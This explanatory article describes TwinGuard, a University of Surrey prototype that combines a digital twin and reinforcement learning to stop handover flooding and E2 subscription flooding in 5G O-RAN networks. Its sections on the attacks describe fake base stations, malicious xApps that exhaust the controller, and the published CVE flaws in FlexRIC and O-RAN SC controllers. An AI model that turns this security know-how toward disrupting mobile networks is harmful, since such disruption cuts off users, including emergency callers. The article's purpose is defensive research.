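# TwinGuard: an AI defence that stops attacks on 5G networks in under a tenth of a second

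## What was announced, and which part of a 5G network does it protect?

TwinGuard is a laboratory prototype of a defence system for 5G mobile networks. Researchers at the University of Surrey in England developed it to detect attacks and block them within a fraction of a second. It combines a digital twin (a virtual copy of a network, kept up to date with live measurements) and reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding actions that lead to good results). It protects the control plane, the part of a network that carries instructions about who connects, where and with what resources, rather than users' calls, messages and web pages. TwinGuard has run on simulated and virtual networks, and its developers talk about deploying it in future 6G systems, which they expect in the early 2030s.

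### The announcement

The University of Surrey announced TwinGuard to the press on 10 March 2026. According to its release, *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*, the system detected and blocked two kinds of attack in under 100 milliseconds in two test environments. Handover flooding uses fake signals to overwhelm the system that manages phones' moves between masts. In E2 subscription flooding, a malicious app bombards the network's controller with requests for data. In the same release, Neha Gupta, who designed the framework, gives a time of under 10 milliseconds, and nothing in it explains the difference.

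The first test environment simulated several mobile masts working together. The second was a fully virtual 5G network, which the team built with the open-source mobile network software OpenAirInterface and ran under a controller called FlexRIC. The team plans to test the framework in larger environments with more cells.

The work was some months old when the press release appeared. Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2025) described the framework in *TwinGuard*, a six-page paper for the 24th IEEE International Conference on Trust, Security and Privacy in Computing and Communications, held in Guiyang, China, from 14 to 17 November 2025. The engineers' association IEEE then published the paper in its online library, IEEE Xplore. The copy of the release on the research news service AlphaGalileo, *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*, gives the publication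 date as 2 February 2026, five weeks before the announcement.

The paper has eight authors: Neha Gupta, Liam O'Driscoll, Taneya Sharma, Mohammad Shojafar, Chuan Heng Foh, Ioana Boureanu, Helen Treharne and Sotiris Moschoyiannis. The AlphaGalileo copy lists only the first six, although it names Moschoyiannis as the leader of the study. According to the announcement, Gupta and Shojafar work at Surrey's 5G/6G Innovation Centre and Moschoyiannis works at its Centre for Cyber Security.

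Shojafar and Moschoyiannis present TwinGuard as an alternative to security systems that follow fixed rules. Such systems usually look for patterns from earlier attacks, and the researchers argue that an attacker can evade them by imitating normal traffic or escalating slowly. TwinGuard is meant to learn what normal activity looks like and react when behaviour departs from it. The announcement gives no figures for a rule-based system facing the same two attacks, so the contrast is so far the developers' argument for their design.

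### From the phone to the core network

A mobile network has two main parts, the radio access network (RAN) and the core network. The RAN consists of the masts, radios and base-station software that connect phones to the operator. The core network checks subscribers' identities, tracks their locations, records their usage for billing and connects them to the internet. The *Basic Architecture* chapter of the textbook 5G Mobile Networks suggests picturing one core for a metropolitan area, with dozens or even hundreds of masts connected to it, typically by cable.

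Suppose a passenger switches on a phone at a railway station. The phone contacts a nearby base station over a temporary radio link, before the network has verified its identity. The base station forwards the request to the control plane of the core network, which runs an identity check using a secret key stored in the phone's SIM card. If the check succeeds, the control plane tells the part of the core that handles users' data to assign the phone an internet address, and tells the base station to set up an encrypted channel to the phone. The passenger can load a web page only after these steps are complete.

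From that moment, two streams run through the same base station. One carries the user's data, including the web page, and the other carries control information. According to *Functional Split*, part of the 5G standard written by the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, the base station routes each to a different function of the core. The control stream stays open for as long as the session lasts, because the core needs it to send the phone further instructions.

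This separation explains why an attacker might target the control plane and leave users' data alone. The control plane admits phones to the network and moves their connections between masts. An attacker who overloads it can cut people off without reading any messages. Encryption protects the content of those messages but does not prevent this kind of attack.

### How a phone changes masts

A handover is the transfer of a phone's connection from one cell to another (a cell is the area that one base station, or one part of it, covers with its signal). The passenger's train leaves the station, the signal from the first base station weakens and another becomes stronger. The network decides when to switch. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, breaks a handover between two base stations into four steps:

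1. The old base station sends the new one a request to take over the phone.
2. The new base station checks whether it can admit the phone. If so, it replies with the settings that the phone will need.
3. The old base station passes those settings on to the phone.
4. The phone moves its connection to the new base station and confirms that it has done so.

3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* specifies that the two base stations exchange the preparation messages directly, without involving the core, and that the new base station afterwards prompts the old one to release the resources it held for the phone. The core becomes involved at the end, when it redirects the user's data to the new base station. It stores data that arrives during the switch, so that no part of the passenger's video call is lost.

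The receiving base station has to do some work for every handover request before the phone arrives, and a flood of fake handover signals exploits this.

### Base stations from several makers

Operators used to buy the radio access network as a closed product from a single supplier. Two changes opened it up. First, 3GPP divided the 5G base station into separate functions. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (Santos, Huff and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for developers, describes three units. The radio unit handles the radio signals at the antenna, the distributed unit does the urgent signal processing, and the central unit handles less urgent work such as processing data packets. The central unit is split into one part for the control plane and another for users' data. Much of this is now software that can run on ordinary cloud servers.

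Dividing the base station was not enough to let operators mix suppliers. The 3GPP standards let manufacturers add their own extensions to the links between the units, and Santos and colleagues explain that this could tie an operator that had bought one unit to the same company for the rest. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry consortium, therefore wrote stricter specifications on top of the 3GPP standards. A radio access network that follows them, with parts from different makers joined by open interfaces, is called an O-RAN.

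The Alliance also added a common software platform, which the older networks lacked, for controlling base stations. It is called the near-real-time controller (near-RT RIC, for RAN Intelligent Controller). Its software evaluates incoming measurements and sends out commands in loops of roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A second controller handles anything slower and sets the policies that the faster one follows.

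The near-real-time controller's decisions come from xApps, which are similar to apps on a phone. O-RAN SC's *O-RAN Architecture Overview* defines them as independent software plug-ins that let third parties extend the network. An operator might install one xApp to spread phones evenly over cells and another to detect unusual traffic.

xApps reach the base stations over a link called the E2 interface. Take the xApp that spreads phones over cells. It first subscribes to reports on how busy each cell is, and the base stations send those measurements over E2 at the agreed times. When one cell fills up, the xApp can respond by changing the signal strength at which phones leave it. The command travels back over E2, and the base stations begin handing phones over to a quieter neighbour. A subscription thus sets off continuing work at both ends of the link, which is why a malicious xApp can do damage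 merely by asking for too much data.

The two attacks in Surrey's tests therefore target different parts of the same system. Handover flooding burdens the procedure that moves phones between cells, and E2 subscription flooding burdens the controller that oversees that procedure. The press release describes the second test environment as a virtual 5G core network, but it presumably included virtual base stations as well, because it used FlexRIC, a near-real-time controller, and such controllers steer base stations.

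FlexRIC is also only one version of the controller. Santos and colleagues note that current versions can all connect to base stations through the standard interface, but differ so much internally that they are not interoperable. FlexRIC comes from the OpenAirInterface project and has a more compact design than the widely used version from the O-RAN Software Community. Using TwinGuard with a different controller would require adapting and testing it again.

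### What openness adds, and what it exposes

The case for the open design is mainly that operators can choose between competing suppliers and add a new function by installing an xApp, instead of waiting for a manufacturer to change its equipment. In *Evolution of O-RAN Near-RT RIC toward 6G*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) list this programmability and the ability to coordinate many base stations at once among the main benefits of the near-real-time controller. They work for China Mobile, Qualcomm and the Chinese equipment maker CICT, which all have a stake in the technology, and they write in their own name, not for the O-RAN Alliance.

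The same features give an attacker more places to start. A closed base station has few connections that an outsider can reach or understand, while an open one has published interfaces, software on shared servers and a platform that runs other companies' code. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists all three as new sources of vulnerability in O-RAN, along with AI-driven control loops, a category that would include TwinGuard.

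Mixing suppliers also means that no single party can certify a command from one end of the network to the other, as Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenTwin*. They saw the problem on their own test network, where the system reported an E2 command as successful although the base station had never carried it out. Nobody was attacking the network, but the fault is still relevant to defence because a security system that sends a command to block an attacker must be able to check whether the block took effect.

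According to a tutorial that Santos and colleagues completed in early 2025, the standards had also left security inside the near-real-time controller, among other subjects, for further study.

The older, closed networks were not necessarily safe, because keeping a design secret makes it harder for defenders as well as attackers to examine. A university group could build and test a defence for the controller like TwinGuard only because the interfaces are public and the software is free to download.

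### What makes a copy a digital twin

Engineers have long tested networks in simulators. A planner enters the positions of the masts and a typical number of phones, then simulates a Friday evening to see where congestion appears. This can be very useful, but the simulator isn't connected to the live network, so it doesn't update when a real mast fails, and running it doesn't change the network.

A digital twin is connected to the real network in both directions. Measurements from the network continually update the copy, so the failed mast drops out of the copy too. Results from the copy then inform what happens in the real network, for example by showing which neighbouring cells will have to take the stranded phones. The response may be automatic, or a person may look at the results and decide. This two-way interaction is central to the definition in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a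 chapter of a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which also requires that a twin be able to make predictions.

The term is less settled for networks. The United Nations agency for telecommunications, ITU (2022), describes a digital twin network as a virtual representation of a physical network, with real-time interactive mapping between the two. In *Network Digital Twin*, a working draft by engineers from telecoms companies, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also regard the two-way flow of data as the main difference between a twin and a simulator. But they note that the industry has no agreed definition, and they allow for some uses in which the twin runs for a time without live data. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone how closely a given twin follows its network.

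The TwinGuard announcement is fairly specific about how the twin follows the network. It describes a live replica that updates every few milliseconds, which would be fast enough to keep up with the near-real-time controller's loops. In the other direction, the system acts on the network to block an attack. Twins of this kind can copy different parts of a network. *What is ORAN Digital Twin?*, a page from ORAN-TWIN, a separate project in which Surrey is a partner, describes replicas of the radio, distributed and central units. In the Surrey tests, the networks were also software, so the twin copied a simulated or virtual network and did not have to reproduce streets, weather or ageing equipment.

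A twin gives a security team a current picture of the network, against which odd behaviour may stand out. It can also be used for testing. The review *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) describes how operators can try out new security policies and AI models in a twin first, which avoids the risks of testing them on the live network. Both uses assume that the twin is accurate. According to the same review, a growing difference between the twin and its network, called twin drift, can lead to unsafe decisions.

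### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning needs such a place more than most kinds of software do, because it learns which action suits each situation by trying actions and seeing the results. Someone cycling to a new job might learn the best route the same way. Nobody tells the cyclist which route to take on each kind of morning, so they try the canal path, the main road and the park, with their arrival time as the only feedback. After some weeks, they know that the main road is quickest before eight, the canal path is quickest after that, and the park is far too slow in rain.

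A program that learns in this way is called an agent. It receives a description of its surroundings instead of the weather and the time of day, chooses from a fixed set of actions instead of routes, and is guided by a reward, a number that the designers define, instead of the arrival time. The agent tries actions, many of them bad at first, and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward over time. For a network defence, the description would come from telemetry, the stream of measurements that network equipment reports about itself, and the actions would be measures such as blocking a source of traffic.

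An agent that experimented on a working mobile network could disconnect thousands of people, some of them in the middle of an emergency call. In a twin, it can fail as often as it needs to without disconnecting anyone. Training agents in a twin predates TwinGuard. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which researchers built a twin of a 5G network with computing power near the masts, used reinforcement learning in the twin to train a program that allocates resources, and then transferred the result to the network. The approach has other uses in security. In moving-target defence, for example, an agent keeps changing a network's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date, while trying to disturb legitimate users as little as possible.

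An agent rewarded only for stopping attacks could do very well by refusing every connection. Its designers therefore also have to penalise false positives, the cases in which a defence treats normal activity as an attack.

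## How do the attacks work, and do they resemble attacks on real networks?

False positives are hard to avoid when defending against a flood, because a flood consists of the same kinds of messages that a network receives every day, such as a phone's report that a neighbouring cell has become stronger or an xApp's request for measurements. Each message uses a little processing time or capacity, and a system that receives far more than it can handle slows down, rejects genuine requests or crashes. Deliberately overloading a system in this way is called a denial-of-service attack.

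### Handover flooding

The University of Surrey does not say in its announcement who sends the fake handover signals or what they consist of, but other research on handovers suggests how an attacker could produce them.

A connected phone keeps measuring the cells around it. Lutz and Valenti (2025), in *Bridging the Security Gap*, explain that it typically sends a measurement report once a neighbouring cell is better than the current one by a set margin. The base station then decides whether to start a handover. According to *You have been warned* (2022), a study of weaknesses in 5G's emergency alerts, the network accepts these measurements without verifying them, although the report is cryptographically protected. That protection stops outsiders from altering the report on its way to the base station, but it can't show whether the reported cell is genuine.

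An attacker therefore needs a fake base station or control of some phones. A fake base station transmits a signal that resembles a neighbouring cell's, which ordinary phones nearby measure and report. Phones that the attacker owns or has infected could presumably report signals that do not exist. Either way, the attacker does not have to break into the operator's computers.

The Hacker News (2021), a security news site, reported that Evangelos Bitsikas and Christina Pöpper of New York University Abu Dhabi found that the weakness affects every generation of mobile networks since 2G. Attackers could exploit it with low-cost equipment.

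The base stations run out of capacity to prepare handovers. For each handover, the old station generates a new encryption key, and the new station may reserve an access code so that the phone does not have to compete with others when it arrives. If the phone never arrives, this work is wasted and the reserved capacity stays blocked for a while. Surrey did not specify in its announcement which of these resources ran short in its tests.

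People who are travelling would probably notice first. As the passenger's train leaves the station, the request to the next cell waits behind hundreds of fake ones, and the call drops when the old signal fades. Someone sitting at home with a strong signal might notice nothing. If the false reports come from customers' own phones, the network may also try to move those phones to a cell that cannot serve them.

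Normal traffic can also cause a sudden burst of handovers, for example when a full train crosses the boundary between two cells. Handovers also fail in normal operation. In *Through the Telco Lens*, Kalntis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) followed about 40 million users of a large European operator for four weeks and modelled how often handovers failed, how long the failures lasted and what caused them. A defence that treated every burst or failure as an attack would constantly raise false alarms. Lutz and Valenti expect handovers to become more frequent in 6G because of its smaller cells and satellite links, which would give attackers more ordinary traffic to hide in.

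A related attack, the signalling storm, gives an idea of how quickly a base station can fill up. A device keeps starting new connections and abandoning them before the network has verified its identity. In *StormShield* (Giustini, Lacava and colleagues, 2026), one malicious device exhausted an undefended test base station in 326 milliseconds on average, and two did so in 312. *Experimental Validation and Mitigation of RRC Storm Attacks in 5G Cellular Networks* (2026) also demonstrates the attack on a testbed with commercial devices.

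Handover flooding involves phones that have already connected, but it also leaves a base station with many unfinished procedures. A defence may therefore have only a fraction of a second to respond. An operator's base station with room for more connections would withstand an attack for longer than the one in the laboratory.

An attack from one location would probably cause only local damage. *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (2026) examines another attack that makes phones send unnecessary signals, in this case location updates to the core network. It concludes that a large-scale overload would require coordinated attacks on several base stations, because operators design the core to serve very many subscribers.

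### E2 subscription flooding

E2 subscription flooding starts inside the operator's own software, because the attacker must control an xApp on the near-real-time controller. Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *Endless Subscriptions*, consider several ways to obtain one. An xApp developer could supply a malicious one. An operator that shares radio equipment with a competitor could install one to worsen the competitor's service. An outsider could break into a running xApp. According to Klement and colleagues, no existing security measure checks whether a new xApp is malicious.

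This is harder than setting up a fake base station in a car park, but it gives the attacker much more direct access to the network's controls. An attacker with an xApp could also do other harm, such as corrupting the data the network uses to make decisions.

The flood uses up the controller's processor time. Klement and colleagues also recorded memory use and found nothing remarkable. The O-RAN Software Community's controller has another bottleneck because it can set up or cancel only one subscription at a time with a base station, and the others have to queue.

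Klement and colleagues used the ordinary functions for subscribing and did not tamper with the content of the requests, so a controller that checked each request for errors would find nothing wrong. The attack can instead be recognised by the number of requests, because a normal xApp is unlikely to send more than 100. In their tests, limiting the number of subscriptions per xApp was enough to keep FlexRIC running.

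They tried the attack on two widely used controllers, with different results:

- **FlexRIC** crashed, both with emulated base-station units and with more realistic base-station software. A successful attack generally took 10 seconds or more. Restarting the controller alone did not help, because it immediately tried to process the messages that had piled up. Only a restart of all components, including the base-station units, restored normal operation.
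- **The O-RAN Software Community's H release** lost its simulated base station after about 22 seconds. When the base station restarted, the part of the controller that manages E2 connections crashed about 4 seconds later.
- **The I release**, a later version of the same controller, kept running, but the flood could prevent newly started base stations from connecting to it. The more requests the xApp sent, the less likely a connection became. A base station that rebooted after a routine update during an attack could therefore have trouble returning to service.

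Klement and colleagues expect that new connections would fail but existing ones would probably continue. The repair could be worse for users than the attack, because restarting every component also cuts off people who are still connected.

All three flaws now have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the FlexRIC flaw in *CVE-2024-34034* (2025) with a severity of 5.7 out of 10, which counts as medium. The flaw in the H release has the same score in *CVE-2024-34035* (2025), and the one in the I release scores 4.3 in *CVE-2024-34036* (2025). The later J release has a flaw in the same area. *CVE-2025-57446* (2025) describes a flaw in its subscription manager that an attacker can exploit remotely with a specially constructed request. This flaw scores 7.5, which counts as high.

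### A demonstration over the air

Much of this work used emulated or simulated base stations. In *VOTA*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with real radio signals at Eindhoven University of Technology. Their base station was a software-defined radio, a programmable device that can act as a mast, and they used cellular modems instead of phones. The setup ran OpenAirInterface software with the FlexRIC controller, as in Surrey's second test environment.

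A malicious xApp sent more subscription requests than the base station could process, and the base station crashed. The connected modem's data rate collapsed in both directions. Liu and colleagues write that the base station could keep up for roughly a few seconds, but they do not publish a measured time to the crash.

The result is more severe than Klement and colleagues expected, since they thought existing connections would probably survive. One reason may be that the base station, the core network and the controller all ran in the same software container on one workstation, so they may have competed for the same processor cores. An operator would normally run these functions on separate machines.

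A second base station on the workstation continued to work normally, but it belonged to a separate experiment and the malicious xApp did not target it, so this result should not reassure operators. Liu and colleagues wanted to show that two research groups can share a testbed without disturbing each other, and they used the attack as a disruptive test case.

### What a fast response buys

A simple queue shows why a defence's speed matters. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real controller.

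Suppose a controller can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 400. An attack adds 900 a second, bringing the total to 1,300. The backlog then grows by 300 requests a second until it fills the controller's buffer, which holds 3,000.

| Time since the attack began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request | Time to clear the backlog after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 30 | 0.03 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
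| 1 second | 300 | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 3,000 (buffer full) | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

The last column assumes that the defence blocks all the attacker's requests and no others. The controller then receives 400 requests a second again and can reduce the backlog by 600 a second.

If the defence responds after 0.1 seconds, hardly anyone will notice the attack. After 1 second, the delay is still within the range of the near-real-time controller's loops, which take up to a second. After 10 seconds, a command arrives 3 seconds late, when the phone it concerns may already have left the cell. The controller also has to start rejecting about 23% of requests. If it rejects them at random, about 92 genuine requests fail every second, and their senders are likely to try again, which adds to the load.

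Responding in 0.1 seconds instead of 1 second helps only modestly in this example, because the buffer takes 10 seconds to fill. The same is true for the controllers that Klement and colleagues crashed, which mostly survived for 10 seconds or longer. The faster response would be decisive for a base station like the one Giustini and colleagues tested, which was full after a third of a second. The value of TwinGuard's speed therefore depends on which resource an attacker exhausts and how large it is.

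The controller here has spare capacity for 600 more requests a second, so an attack that added 500 would cause no lasting backlog. But Klement and colleagues warn against relying on larger machines alone. Real software may also behave less predictably than a queue. FlexRIC, for example, crashed because it was programmed to stop when a certain internal check failed, and the flood made that check fail.

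### Outages without an attacker

Networks have collapsed under too many requests without an attacker. On 22 February 2024, the US operator AT&T installed an update to expand its network that contained a configuration error. Android Authority quotes a finding by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, that the error made the network enter a protective mode and disconnect every device. The regulator investigated the outage in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*.

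AT&T reversed the change within two hours but took more than 12 hours to restore service fully. All the disconnected phones were trying to register again, and the regulator found that the registration systems "were overwhelmed with the high volume of requests". More than 125 million devices lost service, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC* (2024). The outage blocked over 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to the emergency number 911.

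The Japanese operator KDDI had a longer outage in July 2022, which lasted 61 hours and 25 minutes according to its presentation to a government working group, *通信障害における周知広報の課題* (2022). It began with a wrong route setting on a router during maintenance. KDDI acknowledges that it had not designed its congestion controls adequately for the unusual state that followed, so congestion spread across the country. It also had no established procedure for recovering from such a complex overload, which prolonged the outage.

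Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications estimates that about 23.16 million people had trouble making calls and 7.75 million had trouble using data, including customers of KDDI's affiliate in Okinawa. The ministry instructed the companies in writing to prevent a recurrence. Euronews (2022) reported that the failure hindered emergency calls and disrupted internet-connected services in cars from Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. One customer complained that some taxi drivers could not take card payments.

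These outages have effects similar to those of a flood. They also show that an overload can continue for many hours after its cause has ended. The simple queue does not reproduce this, because its backlog clears within seconds.

A defence against flooding could not have prevented either configuration error. It might have helped with what followed, but only if it could regulate genuine traffic as well as block malicious traffic. AT&T's registration requests came from customers, so blocking them as an attack would have prolonged the outage. Letting phones reconnect in groups would have been more useful. TwinGuard would also have been in the wrong part of the network for AT&T's problem, because the core network handles registration, while the Surrey tests concerned handovers and the controller of the radio access network.

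### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese government, did break into telecoms operators, but for a different purpose. Nokia Bell Labs' *As hackers evolve, so does our defense* describes how the group infiltrated telecoms infrastructure across North America and kept long-term access to steal data. The article promotes Nokia's security products, so its broader claims about what AI can do for operators need some caution.

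An intruder who wants to copy data for months has good reason to keep the network running and avoid unusual traffic. A defence that looks for floods of handovers or subscriptions would have had little to detect. Operators need other protection against such intruders, including strict control of administrators' accounts, prompt software updates and monitoring of who reads which data.

An intruder with deep access to an operator's systems might be able to take over an xApp and start a flood from there, much like the outsider Klement and colleagues describe. A defence like TwinGuard could then limit the disruption, although the intruder would still be inside the network. Nokia mentions only data theft in its account of Salt Typhoon.

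### Has anyone used these attacks on a live network?

None of the research or outage reports described above documents handover flooding or E2 subscription flooding against a live network. The evidence that the attacks work comes from laboratories, and it is stronger for E2 subscription flooding, which separate teams have carried out on several versions of the controller software. For handover flooding, there is good evidence that networks accept false measurements, but less evidence of what happens when an attacker sends many of them.

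Someone may have tried such an attack even though no case is documented. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, collected 32 attacks on O-RAN systems from 18 papers, including denial-of-service attacks over the E2 interface. They deliberately included only academic work with a working demonstration or experiment, which excludes incidents at operators. Operators may also not disclose such incidents, or may record them as ordinary congestion.

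Attackers have also had few targets so far. More than 30 operators have committed to O-RAN, but Villa and colleagues still describe pilot deployments as emerging. E2 subscription flooding requires a network that has open interfaces and runs a near-real-time controller with xApps. Such networks could become more common as operators install more of these controllers. Klement and colleagues report that some customer projects already use FlexRIC with the programming approach that made it crash.

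## How does TwinGuard detect and stop an attack?

TwinGuard works in a loop. Measurements from the network update the digital twin, a reinforcement learning agent reads the twin's current state and chooses an action, and the next measurements show whether the action worked. In its announcement, the University of Surrey only outlines this loop and does not disclose the learning algorithm, the measurements the agent reads, the actions it can take, the reward, the training data or where in the network the agent runs. Teams that have built similar systems have published more detail, which gives an idea of what each step involves.

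### Around the loop

If a malicious xApp starts flooding the controller with subscription requests, TwinGuard can detect this only through telemetry. In an O-RAN, base stations report measurements for each phone at a set interval. Frequent reports help a digital twin match its network more accurately but take more resources to collect. *AI Enabled KPM Granularity Control xApp for O-RAN Digital Twins* presents an xApp that adjusts the interval for each phone. However, reports about phones would reveal little about this attack. TwinGuard would also need to know how many subscriptions each xApp has requested, which the controller would have to report.

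The twin then turns the incoming messages into a current picture of the network. The same xApp design has three layers: the O-RAN equipment, a twin that receives, processes and stores the equipment's messages, and the applications that use the twin. In such a system, the agent would be one of the applications. It would not have to interpret raw messages, because the twin could show that one xApp holds 2,000 subscriptions while the others hold fewer than 50.

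The agent must receive this picture as a fixed list of numbers. In *X-RIC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that divide a network's resources among services, the list contains the performance figures from the previous time step, the current rate of incoming traffic and the demands of each service. For a defence against flooding, it might include the rate of handover requests, the share of handovers that fail, the number of subscriptions per xApp and the controller's processor load.

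Next, the agent chooses an action and the network carries it out. For example, the controller could refuse further subscriptions from the suspicious xApp. In a handover flood, the base stations could ignore reports about a cell that does not exist. Surrey's announcement mentions only blocking, so it is unclear whether TwinGuard can slow down a suspicious source instead of blocking it.

Countermeasures use capacity too. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) describes a defence for networks of connected devices in which a central controller installs blocking rules. Each new rule adds to the controller's queue, so if requests arrive faster than the controller can process them, even a correct response to an attack can make the overload worse. If 500 phones report the same fake cell, one command to ignore that cell would therefore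 be better than 500 commands to block the phones.

Finally, new measurements have to confirm that the action took effect, because a network can report that a command succeeded without carrying it out. This happened on Zhang and colleagues' test network.

Some designs check each command before sending it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the twin predicts the range of likely outcomes for each xApp action, and the action proceeds only if the whole range is safe. *BALLAST* (2026) argues for a similar check in industrial control systems, where most twins only observe or diagnose. Surrey's announcement doesn't mention one. Such a check would protect users from a badly chosen block, but the twin would have little time to make the prediction when a base station fills up in a third of a second.

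### Where the agent might run

The agent would most naturally run as an xApp on the near-real-time controller, because the E2 interface would let it receive measurements and send commands. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning xApps that work this way, but they manage network resources rather than security.

The location has a drawback for a defence, because an E2 subscription flood uses up the processor time of the platform on which the agent would run. If FlexRIC crashed, as it did in earlier experiments by Klement and colleagues, the agent would presumably stop too. An agent on a separate server would keep running, but its measurements and commands would have further to travel, and it would need a way to reach the network that did not depend on the overloaded controller.

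### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, which has five elements:

- **States (S)** are the situations the network can be in, such as normal traffic, a busy evening or a flood in progress.
- **Actions (A)** are the options open to the agent, for example allowing, limiting or blocking a source of requests.
- **Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a),** give the chance that the network moves from state s to state s′ after action a. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the network got there.
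- **The reward (r)** is the number the agent receives after each step.
- **The discount factor (γ)** lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count.

A rule that assigns an action to each state is called a policy, written π. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Because γ is below 1, each reward counts for less than the one before it.

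The choice of γ matters a great deal for a defence that acts quickly. If the agent decides every 10 milliseconds and γ is 0.9, the penalty for a crash one second (100 steps) away shrinks to about 0.003% of its full size, so the agent would practically ignore it. Some controllers in the flooding experiments took 10 seconds (1,000 steps) or longer to crash. With γ at 0.999, the agent would still count about 37% of the penalty for a crash 10 seconds away.

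Nobody knows the transition probabilities of a real mobile network. Reinforcement learning is popular for xApps partly because it does not need them in advance. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) explains that an agent can learn a policy from telemetry without an explicit model of the network.

The state is also partly hidden. In *BRAIN* (2026), which develops an agent for dividing up network capacity, the agent receives only noisy, incomplete telemetry, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process. The problem is harder for a security agent because no measurement is labelled "attack". When it detects a burst of handover requests, for example, it has to estimate how likely they are to be fake.

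### How the penalty changes the decision

The designers express their priorities through the reward. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a common form, the benefit of the service minus a weighted penalty for breaking the operator's quality limits. Security agents also need a penalty for the harm their own actions cause. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, the agents had to keep an intruder out of a computer network while disrupting its normal use as little as possible. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), a defence for connected household and other devices, one parameter sets whether the agent is lenient or quick to block, and every block it has already made lowers its reward.

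A small example shows how much depends on the weight of such a penalty. All the numbers are invented and have nothing to do with TwinGuard's actual settings. A cell suddenly receives a burst of handover requests. From the measurements, the chance of an attack is 80%, and the chance that a full train has just arrived is 20%. The agent has three options:

- If it **allows** all the requests, an attack does 10 points of damage. A genuine train costs nothing.
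- If it **limits** them, an attack does 3 points of damage. If the train is genuine, 30% of the passengers lose their connection.
- If it **blocks** them all, an attack does no damage, but on a genuine train every passenger loses the connection.

Let w be the penalty for disconnecting the whole train. The expected reward is −0.8 × 10 = −8 for allowing, −(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.3w) for limiting and −0.2w for blocking.

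| Penalty w | Allow | Limit | Block | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8 | −2.7 | −1 | Block |
| 20 | −8 | −3.6 | −4 | Limit |
| 100 | −8 | −8.4 | −20 | Allow |

The measurements are the same in all three rows. Blocking is best when w is below about 17, and limiting is best from there to about 93. Above that, the agent should let the requests through even though they are probably an attack. An operator whose passengers may be making emergency calls might well set w high. Stronger evidence can also change the best action. With w at 20 and a 95% chance of an attack, the average penalty is 1 point for blocking and 3.15 for limiting, so the agent should block.

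Now suppose the burst lasts for more than one step and the agent can learn from what it lets through. If it limits the requests for one step, it can tell from the phones that get through whether the train is real, and then make the right choice at every later step without further loss. It learns nothing if it blocks everything, so it stays just as uncertain at each step.

With w at 5, blocking looked best, scoring −1 against −2.7 for limiting. But blocking now loses 1 point at every step, for a total loss of 1/(1 − γ) points. With γ at 0.5, the total is 2 points, so the agent should still block. With γ at 0.9, it is 10 points, so limiting the requests briefly is much better. TwinGuard may only be able to allow or block, in which case it would not have this option.

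### How the agent learns which action is best

The agent has to estimate the values in such a table from experience, and there are several ways to do this. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that learns to control a hospital's firewall in a twin of the hospital's network. This agent stores its past experiences and learns from a mixture of them, because events that follow each other closely are too similar to teach it much. A second, slowly changing copy of its neural network keeps the estimates stable.

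The defence for connected devices uses another method, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the agent's choices directly but limits how far they can shift in one update. *Service-oriented Attention HAPPO for xApps Coordination in Digital Twin Enabled AI-RAN* (He, Shojafar and Tafazolli, 2026) uses a method from the same family to coordinate several xApps. Mohammad Shojafar also co-wrote TwinGuard, but the projects are separate, and it would be a guess to conclude that TwinGuard learns in the same way.

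Shojafar says that TwinGuard's AI understands what "normal" looks like, which could mean two things. The system might contain a separate detector that learns the usual patterns in the telemetry and flags departures from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes this kind of detection, which needs no fixed thresholds. Or the agent might have no explicit model of normality and have learned only whether allowing or blocking requests brings more reward in different states.

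The announcement is consistent with either design, but the difference matters for attacks that were not in the agent's training. A detector trained on normal traffic may flag a new kind of attack, though it will also flag harmless changes, such as a software update that alters how phones report. An agent that learned only from rewards was trained against particular attacks, and its response to anything else depends on how closely the measurements resemble those from its training.

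### Why train in a twin?

Trial and error on a live network could disconnect users and would be slow. An agent typically needs to try thousands of actions to find an effective strategy, and attacks and countermeasures take time to unfold, as Hammar (2026) points out in *CSLE*, which describes a platform for training security agents.

Training on recorded data also avoids having the agent experiment on a running network, and *2OffRAN* takes this approach to handovers. But an operator may have years of data on ordinary handovers and none on a handover flood, and the records can't show what would have happened if the network had responded differently. In a twin, the trainers can start an attack whenever they like. For this reason, agents in *Kraken* (2026), a proposed design for managing 6G networks, practise on rare and extreme events in a twin, which is later refined with measurements from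 the live network.

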